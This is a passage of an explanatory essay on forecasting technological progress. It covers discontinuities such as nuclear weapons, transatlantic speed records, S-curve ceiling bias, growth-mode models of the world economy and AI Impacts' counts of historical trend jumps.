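For c = 10 the exponent is about 2.367, already below the August record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 9/4.

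Refining the old method could not have produced that figure, because mathematicians had proved that a broad family of laser-method techniques could not get below about 2.3078. The use of AI alone does not explain the size of the step either, since Dupont and colleagues had used AI on the old method.

OpenAI's proof covered complex numbers. Within weeks, other papers had re-proved the bound and extended it to other number systems, including *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). In November, OpenAI proved that no exact method built from the four arithmetic operations can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It begins with a circuit that sorts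 a list and checks neighbouring entries for repeats. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such circuits could be compressed until they were smaller than the minimum size for that task, which is a contradiction. OpenAI also encoded the result in Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, and three proof checkers accepted the version for methods without division. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Since the upper and lower bounds now meet, the record cannot fall further, and any curve that projects it below 9/4 is wrong.

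None of this makes computers faster. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is enormous. If the overhead multiplied the work by a trillion, to take an illustrative figure, the new method would beat the textbook one only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows, which no computer could store. Even without any overhead, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would cut the work for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices only about threefold. A forecaster of mathematical results would have missed the field's largest advance in 36 years, but forecasts of computing speed would not have been affected.

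### Why the old record gives little warning

In all three cases the record measured how well people were using a principle that had its own limit. Better chemistry could not have produced a bomb thousands of times as powerful as TNT, and a better laser method could not have produced an exponent of 2.25. With more data on the old principle, a forecaster would have become more confident in the old rate but learned nothing about the alternative.

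A threshold can also hide progress. The relative effectiveness of the best available explosive did not change while physicists were learning to sustain a chain reaction, because an unfinished bomb has no explosive power.

Late understanding matters because the steady effort that normally smooths progress cannot begin until someone sees the opportunity. Before fission was discovered in December 1938, no government could have been working on a crude fission bomb. Steady work on ceramic superconductors had not begun before their discovery either, because most researchers looking for superconductors had focused on metals and alloys.

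After a breakthrough, money and effort arrive all at once. Forecasters who extend a trend by calendar year assume that researchers will keep working about as hard as before. If a government raises spending a hundredfold, the metric would leave its old path even if progress per dollar stayed the same or fell a good deal. After the 1986 discovery of superconductivity in a ceramic at a record temperature, laboratories turned to similar ceramics, and the largest jump in that record came within about a year.

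A forecaster who watches the right metric can predict some of these jumps. Grace's example is intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic must fly at roughly 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft that had made the crossing by 1945 flew at under 300. Anyone who saw the range of rockets growing could have predicted that the speed record for the crossing would jump as soon as a rocket could make it. Before 1938, forecasters had no comparable series to follow for fission.

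### Cost, warning signs and hindsight

The bomb looks much less revolutionary when measured by cost per unit of explosive energy. AI Impacts found that early nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper by this measure than TNT or ammonium nitrate, whether one counts the cost of an extra bomb or the average cost. The evidence is weak, but it fits the argument that steady demand keeps progress smooth, since armies had always cared more about the cost of a given amount of destruction than about the weight of the explosive.

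Energy also overstates the damage. The radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a 21,000-tonne explosion devastates about as much ground as 760 separate one-tonne explosions. But delivering 760 tonnes of bombs would have taken around a hundred of the largest bombers of 1945, with their crews, while the nuclear bomb needed only one. The price of the explosive doesn't include that saving, or reflect what mattered most to governments after the war, which was that a single aircraft could destroy a city. For a forecaster of military power, this was a discontinuity even if the price per tonne of TNT hardly changed.

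Insiders could also follow many steps between 1938 and 1945. In early 1939, several laboratories confirmed that fission releases extra neutrons. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of one rare form of uranium. The average number of further fissions that each fission caused was also a metric of progress. Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia University measured it at about 0.87 in a pile of graphite and uranium in 1941, and their reactor in Chicago raised it just above 1 in December 1942. The test explosion of July 1945 would not have astonished someone with access to those results.

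That leaves the forecaster with at most six and a half years' warning, and most people had less because of secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and correctly guessed why, but he was a specialist who read the field's journals. The intermediate steps are a good reason to watch laboratories, but they don't do much to justify trusting a curve of explosive power. A planner making a 20-year forecast in 1930 would have had neither the curve nor the laboratory results to go on.

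Hindsight is a more serious problem for the view. People remember the three cases because the breakthroughs worked, so these cases cannot show how often trends break. Announcements of breakthroughs that later fail look much the same at first. In July 2023, researchers in South Korea reported that a material called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature, but within weeks other laboratories found that it did not. A forecaster who moved the trend line after every such report would often have to move it back.

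Defenders can answer that rare breakthroughs may still account for much of the expected progress. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of a breakthrough worth 100 years of progress at the trend rate. A trend forecast for the next year will be about right 99 times in 100. But over 30 years, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 26%, and breakthroughs add an average of 30 years of progress, as much as the trend provides.

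The result depends heavily on that 1% yearly rate. At 1%, we would expect about ten breakthroughs among the roughly 1,000 yearly observations that Farmer and Lafond tested, but they found little sign of such extremes. At 0.1%, a sample that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none, but the average gain over 30 years would fall to three years. Their sample could also miss a breakthrough of any size if it arrived as a different product, just as a price series for TNT would not include the atomic bomb.

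## The view that pace changes when one technology replaces another

Each of Farmer and Lafond's cost records follows a single product. Many of the records that contain jumps instead follow a task, such as crossing an ocean, and show the best performance by any technology at the time. This suggests a position between the other two views. Each technology improves fairly smoothly, but the record for the task bends or jumps when a faster-improving technology overtakes the old one.

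### How two smooth curves can produce a jump

Suppose an old technology scores 100 on some metric and improves by 1% a year, while a new one scores only 10 but improves by 10% a year. The new one catches up in year 27, when both score about 131. If people can already use it for the task, the record starts rising by 10% a year instead of 1%, so the pace changes without a jump.

Now suppose the new technology can't do the task at all until year 40, perhaps because it is too heavy. By then it scores 453 and the old one 149. The record triples at once, a discontinuity of about 112 years, although neither technology did anything unusual that year. When both technologies grow exponentially, the size of the jump in years of progress is

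D × (r_new / r_old − 1)

where D is the number of years for which the new technology was better but unusable, and r_new and r_old are the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. In this example, each year of delay adds 8.6 years to the jump.

### Crossing the Atlantic

For about 80 years before the First World War, passenger liners gradually became faster. The speed record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or roughly 0.3 knots a year. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted about 29 knots for 1919.

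The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 26 knots in 1903. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even this overstates the aeroplane's lead, because it compares a momentary top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles. The early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, far short of the roughly 1,600 miles required for a non-stop crossing.

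In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the ocean liner record. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at 351 years. On these figures, aircraft speed had risen by only about 9% a year since 1903. If aircraft had had enough range to make the crossing in 1911, the same trend would have given a speed of about 53 knots, and the record would have doubled instead of quadrupling.

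A forecaster who watched both curves could have predicted that the record would jump, and that the jump would be larger the later it came. Predicting the date required a third curve, for aircraft range, which doubled at least 13 times in those 16 years. At that average rate, misjudging the required range by a factor of two would have shifted the forecast by little more than a year. Some people did expect the crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for it, and suspended the contest during the war.

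The jump also brought a lasting change of pace. Between 1919 and 1945 the record rose from 106 to 288 knots, or 7 knots a year, more than 20 times the yearly gain in the age of liners. Passengers switched to aircraft much later. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* dates the decline of liner services to the 1950s, so a forecaster predicting how most people would cross the ocean could have ignored the 1919 flight for decades.

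### Missiles

For the intercontinental missiles described earlier, physics links range and speed directly. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a coasting missile fired at the best angle to cover a distance R must have a horizontal speed of

√(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this gives the 7,000 knots mentioned earlier.

The Soviet R-7, which made the first successful intercontinental test flight in August 1957, probably averaged about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates a discontinuity of about 500 years. The exact speed hardly matters, because the discontinuity would be below 100 years only if the missile had flown slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

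Germany's V-2 rocket already had a range of about 320 kilometres in 1944. A forecaster could have calculated from the formula that an eightfold increase in range required slightly less than a threefold increase in speed. That would have ruled out a gradual rise from aeroplane speeds to missile speeds, though it would not have given the date. Grace notes that the jump was still not inevitable, since it would not have happened if aeroplanes had improved as fast as rockets.

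These forecasts look easier in hindsight, when we know which new technology to watch. Many technologies improve quickly for a while and then stall. If aircraft range had levelled off at 1,000 miles, the speed of aircraft would have made no difference to the record for non-stop crossings. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of where the new technology's performance will level off.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

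Forecasters usually describe this flattening with an S-curve. The simplest one is the logistic curve, in which a quantity Q grows according to

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L)

Here L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As Q approaches L, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The solution is

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

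where t₀ is the date at which Q reaches half its ceiling.

Long before the midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L is almost the same as L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). The ceiling and the midpoint affect the early data only through the product L × e^(−kt₀), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can look almost the same as a low ceiling with an early one. The table shows three logistic curves with k = 0.3.

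| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 15 | 50 | 67 | 91 |
| 25 | 95 | 182 | 668 |

In year 5, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the data by about 4%, which ordinary noise would easily hide.

S-curves fitted early in a technology's adoption tend to underestimate its ceiling, according to *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis supervised by Lafond, Farmer and Matthew Ives. Wagenvoort simulated thousands of adoption records with a known ceiling, then fitted S-curves to the early part of each. When adoption had reached 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only about 40% of its true value, even with the right type of curve and the right model of the noise. The fits also put the midpoint about three years too early.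 The bias lasted until adoption had reached 30–40% of the ceiling.

A more common fitting method, non-linear least squares, gave a median estimate of about 70% of the true ceiling, but its estimates varied far more, with the middle half ranging from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The growth rate was much easier to estimate, because it depends on the steepness of the curve so far.

Wagenvoort uses that last fact to correct the bias. He simulates many records, using the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data and a ceiling he chooses. He then fits those records the same way and measures how far the estimated ceilings fall short of the chosen one at each stage of adoption. The gap between the last real observation and the estimated midpoint indicates which stage the real technology has reached. If the simulated estimates at that stage average 40% of the true ceiling and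 the original estimate was 400, the corrected ceiling is 400/0.4, or 1,000.

In simulations at 5% adoption, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling. It also widened the range of the middle half of the estimates, from 20–55% of the true ceiling to about 60–125%. The method assumes that the forecaster knows the type of curve and the structure of the noise, and it becomes less reliable when the data are noisy.

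That is a serious limit for real technologies. For solar power, the correction suggests about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from about 1,850 in 2024, which would require growth of 30% a year. The solar data are about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and Wagenvoort presents the figure as a demonstration of the method. Elsewhere in the thesis, he and his co-authors use the shapes of 120 historical adoption curves, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, to forecast solar output in 2050. Even with this much richer evidence, their 90% interval runs from 13 to 470 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a 36-fold range.

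A forecaster who fits an S-curve early will therefore tend to predict too early an end to growth. While a technology is young, extending its growth rate for a few years is usually safer than trusting an estimated ceiling.

### What to expect after a jump

The Atlantic record both jumped and changed pace in 1919, and this combination seems to be common. Of the 38 historical trends that AI Impacts had collected, Grace counted 15 whose rate of progress had changed sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record for light intensity rose by about 0.5% a year until roughly 1943, when researchers produced very bright flashes with argon. Over the next 65 years it rose by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers.

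Grace infers that someone who has just seen a jump should think further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Her count shows that changes of pace usually come with jumps, but a forecaster needs to know how often jumps bring a change of pace. The trends averaged more than two discontinuities each, so there were more than 76 in total, and her count establishes only that at least 14 of them came with a change of pace.

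Some of the overlap may also be an artefact of sparse data. Suppose a metric at 600 has been rising by 2 units a year and starts rising by 20. If the next observation comes ten years later, it will be 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in ten years, which counts as a 90-year discontinuity even though the metric never jumped.

Some jumps are followed by long periods without further progress. The Egyptians raised the height record for structures from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century of their first great pyramid, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, apparently remained the largest ship for 40 years.

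The overtaking mechanism helps to tell these cases apart. Aircraft were already improving faster than ships before they took the record, which was good reason to expect the faster pace to continue. The *Great Eastern* was an extreme version of an existing kind of ship, and its size gave no reason to expect later ships to grow faster. After a jump, a forecaster should find out what caused it and use the new technology's own rate of improvement, if there are past data on it. The same question arises in AI with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering and may have changed the pace of progress.

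### Growth modes in the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar idea to all of human history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three modes of growth, each with its own fixed doubling time, to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
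| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this model a new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy. It keeps growing at its own faster rate until it dominates the total. To combine an old sector x with a new sector y, Hanson uses

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, total output is the sum of the sectors' outputs. If a is very large, the total equals the output of whichever sector is bigger, as with the Atlantic speed record, and the change of pace is sudden. If a is small, the sectors depend on each other and the change is gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the shift from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the shift to industry he estimates only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools for farming. On his account, we are still in the middle of that slow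 transition, which is why world output was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3.

A new growth mode might be visible before it affects total output. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was taking about a century to double. But he chose journals with hindsight, and he acknowledges that sectors growing faster than the economy almost always slow down.

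Hanson also tried the method on data up to 1900. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late.

Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the growth mode before it. If another mode repeated the pattern, the economy would double about every two weeks, and Hanson thought such a mode might arrive within a century. In the December 2000 version of the paper, he suggested a doubling time of days. Both figures are based on only three earlier transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters, so neither deserves much confidence.

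### One accelerating curve

In work for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. In his model the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Like the hyperbola in the first section, such a curve goes to infinity at a finite date, and his median estimate of that date is 2047. He takes this as a sign that growth is unstable, since output can't become infinite.

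His own tests show where the curve fits badly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier surprises to the data. If the model were right, a given run of three such results would have about a one in a thousand chance of occurring. This suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break.

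Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output had taken 19 years to double, an average of about 3.7% a year.

Hanson reports an average error of under 2% for his three-mode model and 10% for the best hyperbola. But his model has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, so its closer fit is not surprising.

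### Whether the early data can settle it

A more basic problem is that there are no measurements of the world economy from periods as early as 5000 BC. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concludes that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running acceleration.

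A modest error in a population estimate can even reverse the apparent trend. Suppose there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500. The population then doubled about every 1,800 years in the first period and every 1,300 years in the second, so growth accelerated. If the true figure for AD 1 was 300 million, the doubling times become about 1,600 and 2,600 years, so growth slowed.

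Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of this criticism in a reply to Garfinkel but still favoured continuous acceleration. He argued that poor data also weaken the case for separate growth modes. He added that growth kept accelerating after 1500, the period with the best data, and that three fixed growth rates fit this period badly. He did accept an overtaking explanation for early farming, in which the food people grew gradually became large compared with the food they found. *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, also treats continuous acceleration and a new growth mode as possible explanations of modern growth.

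The two models imply different warning signs. If growth follows a single accelerating curve, the whole economy should tend to grow faster as it gets larger. If growth comes in modes, the whole economy may grow steadily for a long time while a small sector grows much faster. Suppose a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth is about 4% in the first year, which would hardly attract attention. Five years later it is 24%, although neither part of the economy has changed pace.

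## How often historical trends have jumped

Supporters of each view can point to real cases, so more examples will not settle which view a planner should adopt. Knowing how often trends jump would help more. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to estimate this by measuring 38 historical trends.

### How the researchers chose and measured trends

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. To collect them, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. They also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each suggestion they looked for a related metric with usable data, and they left about fifty unexamined or unfinished. They skipped metrics that would obviously jump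 for no interesting reason, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

At each data point with at least two earlier ones, a researcher decided what rate of progress to expect. By default, the researcher assumed a linear or exponential trend and used the average rate between the previous data point and some earlier one. The choice of starting point can greatly change the result. Suppose a metric stayed at 100 from 1900 to 1967, then rose by 10 a year to 340 in 1991, and reached 490 in 1992. If the trend starts in 1967, the gain of 150 in 1992 equals 15 years of progress made in one year, so the discontinuity is 14 years. If the trend starts in 1900, the average rate is only about 2.6 a year and the discontinuity is 56 years. In a case like this, AI Impacts would usually start in 1967.

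### The ten largest clear jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large (at least 100 years). Only 20 of the 88 were robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Columbus's second crossing of the Atlantic, in 1493, came out 1,465 years ahead of trend but did not count as robust, because there was hardly any earlier record to compare it with.

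One event can cause discontinuities in several metrics, so the number of events is more informative than the number of discontinuities. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and ten events produced all 14 discontinuities that were both large and robust.

| Year | Event | Metric | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
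| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
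| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower in 1889 and the Burj Khalifa in 2009, produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years.

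Before 1858, messages from London to New York went by ship, and the fastest steamships took about nine days. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast people could send 140 characters, or roughly 25 words. The first transatlantic cable, completed in 1858, took more than 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that rate, 140 characters would take about four hours, still some fifty times faster than a ship, though a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after six weeks.

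It took eight years to lay a cable that lasted. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of financial support. When an expedition set out in 1865, the cable snapped after 1,062 miles and the crew lost the end at sea. The American businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts between 1857 and 1866, investing his own money and founding new companies when old ones collapsed. Without him the cable might have been laid years later, but the jump would have been about as large.

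The telegraph fits the overtaking pattern. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the only obstacle was the ocean. A forecaster in 1850 could have worked out that message speed would jump once a cable worked, but could hardly have guessed that the first one would last six weeks. The jump also came partly from the narrow metric, which counted only messages sent across an ocean. Over land, systems such as the semaphore, a chain of signalling towers, had already outpaced any messenger, but they could not cross an ocean. AI Impacts had expected this restriction to make a discontinuity more likely.

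### Famous inventions without a large jump

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American syphilis deaths, even though penicillin is probably the best-known medical breakthrough of the 20th century and doctors soon preferred it to every other treatment for the disease. The largest departure from the trend came around 1940 and equalled about five years of progress at the previous rate. Two years later, there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of the fall in deaths.

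The older treatment for syphilis, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. But it took about a year and was often toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin took about eight days and cured roughly 85%. If nearly everyone completed the new treatment, the share of all patients cured would have risen from about 23% to 85%. That is a large improvement, but the arsenic drugs had replaced mercury only about 30 years earlier, and mercury killed many patients and may not have worked at all. AI Impacts had no precise data on the total burden of treatment, but tentatively guessed that penicillin was not a large discontinuity by that measure either.

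Telecommunications improved enormously without a clear break. Engineers measure a cable's performance by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance the signal travels before it needs a boost. On this metric, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015, despite the switch from electrical signals to light. Optical fibre was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend, but growth had been speeding up for more than a century, and a curve that allows for this removes the jump. The main dataset also overstates the advantage of early fibre because it leaves out small improvements. The best coaxial cable of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second over about 1 kilometre, and the first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits per second over up to 10 kilometres. Fibre was therefore about 1.6 times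 as good, a gain equal to less than five years of progress at the 11% a year typical of the coaxial period. AI Impacts has since warned that this case study contains uncorrected errors, but thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

Particle accelerators have an even smoother record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) covers the energy of the particles, the energy available in their collisions and the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects a fast-moving object. All three grew exponentially, and none suddenly jumped by ten years' worth of progress at its previous rate.

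Two of the trends come from AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used yearly ratings of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate, came in 2008, when a strong new program and faster computers entered the rankings at the same time. These ratings come from games on standard hardware, so they leave out Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

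The other AI case is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling contest. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every entrant in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how one expresses the error rate. This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet. On the measure that gives three years, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead, so AlexNet had almost no chance of counting as a discontinuity on that measure.

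Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a doubtful case of a jump. Many people credit it with creating the cotton economy of the American South. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. The range is wide because the surviving figures are for improved copies made about two years later. In the same data, two obscure earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, though this may be because records of intermediate steps are missing.

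Other evidence suggests that Whitney's gin was less revolutionary than its reputation. American cotton production was already growing rapidly in the few years before the gin and continued at about the same pace afterwards. Some growers kept using the older foot-powered gin for at least another sixty years. Whitney's machine also damaged the fibre, which a count of pounds per day does not measure. Angela Lakwete, a historian of the cotton gin, describes the whole period as one of continuity.

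An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it broke a trend. People remember penicillin because it saved lives, and it would have saved just as many even if the previous drug had been nearly as good.

### Which metrics jump

The type of metric is a better guide. AI Impacts distinguished products, which people use, from technical quantities such as the energy of a particle beam. It also distinguished features, which are desirable but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship, from performance metrics, which roughly capture what people are trying to achieve.

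| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. The gap is partly due to overlap between trends. Two measures of warship size and four of building height account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities, and a single tall building can appear in several of the height trends. The product-feature trends therefore provide much less evidence than 16 independent trends would.

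Steady effort may also explain part of the gap, because it should tend to keep progress smooth. If nobody is trying to maximise a quantity, it can stay far below what is technically possible until someone has a special reason to push it up. The Paris Gun seems to be an example. Germany built it in the First World War to frighten the people of Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 42 kilometres. Engineers could perhaps have built such a weapon much earlier, but it would not have been worth the trouble, because the gun was inaccurate, its payload was small and its barrel wore out quickly. Physicists, by contrast, wanted more energetic particle beams all along, and chess programmers wanted to win, so in both fields each new improvement soon appeared in the record.

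Grace lists this idea as an open question, and the transatlantic records count against a strong version of it. Liner companies had competed for decades for the Blue Riband, the title for the fastest ship in regular service. Yet four of the ten events in the table (the two cables, the flight and the missile) came from three trends in transatlantic speed. Direct effort seems to smooth progress within a technology but do little to prevent a jump when a different technology arrives.

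Only three of the trends tracked something close to overall value, such as the cost of an explosion of a given size. None of the three jumped, and the 53 cost records that Farmer and Lafond tested were also smooth. But the three trends were among the hardest to measure, so researchers could easily have missed a jump.

Irregular trends were also more likely to have jumped. Grace found at least one discontinuity in all ten trends whose shape had changed between roughly linear and roughly exponential, but in only about half of the 20 with a consistent shape. Forecasters can't make full use of this pattern, because in some cases the jump itself probably made the trend irregular.

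### How selection and judgment affect the counts

AI Impacts looked for trends that might have jumped, so its counts probably overstate how common jumps are. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large robust discontinuity, and the researchers treat this share as a loose upper limit for technological trends in general. But the selection may have biased the sample less than this suggests. Grace reports that many suggested breakthroughs turned out not to be discontinuous, while the team found discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking for them. If people are bad at guessing which trends jumped, a sample of their guesses is closer to a random one.

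In *Added techprior database*, Nuño Sempere (2020) examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, a sample not chosen with jumps in mind. Relying mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated the discontinuity as big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

That 24% is not directly comparable with the 32%, because Sempere did not calculate years of progress. For example, he rated the Wright brothers' contribution to aviation as a big discontinuity. Their first flights, in 1903, could not count as one in AI Impacts' record of aircraft speed, because the record begins with them and AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. The only discontinuity in that record is a jump of 19 years' progress in 1956. Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 cases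 would pass the stricter test, which would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies, which allows a rough check on that guess. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts' measurements confirmed only three. If the same ratio held for all 12, about five of the 50 would qualify, or 10%. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but both estimates are well below 32%, as expected if AI Impacts' sample leaned towards trends with jumps.

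Sparse data can distort the counts in either direction. Gaps in the record can create false jumps, as they may have with the early cotton gins, but they also make it harder to call a real jump robust. AI Impacts did not class the printing press's effect on book prices as a robust discontinuity, partly because paper had apparently caused a similar fall not long before. Sempere thinks the robustness requirement excludes many real jumps that lack good data.

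Grace judged robustness herself. She has corrected enough mistakes to assume that others remain, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events. An error of that size would change the rate of jumps by less than a third, far less than the difference between the 32% of trends in AI Impacts' sample and the 8–10% suggested by Sempere's sample.

### From counts to a forecast

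The average trend in AI Impacts' sample had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, which seems low enough to ignore in most plans.

AI Impacts got a yearly rate of 0.1% by calculating a rate for each trend and taking the mean. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives about 0.02%, because a few trends stretch back thousands of years with poor data. Sempere also reached roughly 0.1% a year, by estimating a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump and a 1% yearly chance if it does. That 1% comes from an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if later. The average wait was 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology, so the agreement with AI Impacts depends partly on his choice of starting date.

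Jumps look much more important as a share of progress. In the average trend, large robust discontinuities accounted for about 14% of progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. The two results are compatible because a jump takes little time but brings a lot of progress. But they lead to very different forecasts for a field that makes a lot of progress in a few years.

Suppose a metric will double ten times and a typical jump is worth two doublings, about as much as aircraft increased the speed of crossing the Atlantic. If 16% of the progress comes from jumps, they account for 1.6 of the ten doublings, so we should expect 0.8 jumps. If jumps occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%, however long the doublings take.

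| Time needed for ten doublings | Chance of a jump, from the yearly rate | Chance of a jump, from the share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 26% | 55% |
| 30 years | 3% | 55% |
| 3 years | 0.3% | 55% |

The last row matches the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported for AI time horizons in November 2026. At that rate, the two methods differ by a factor of almost 200.

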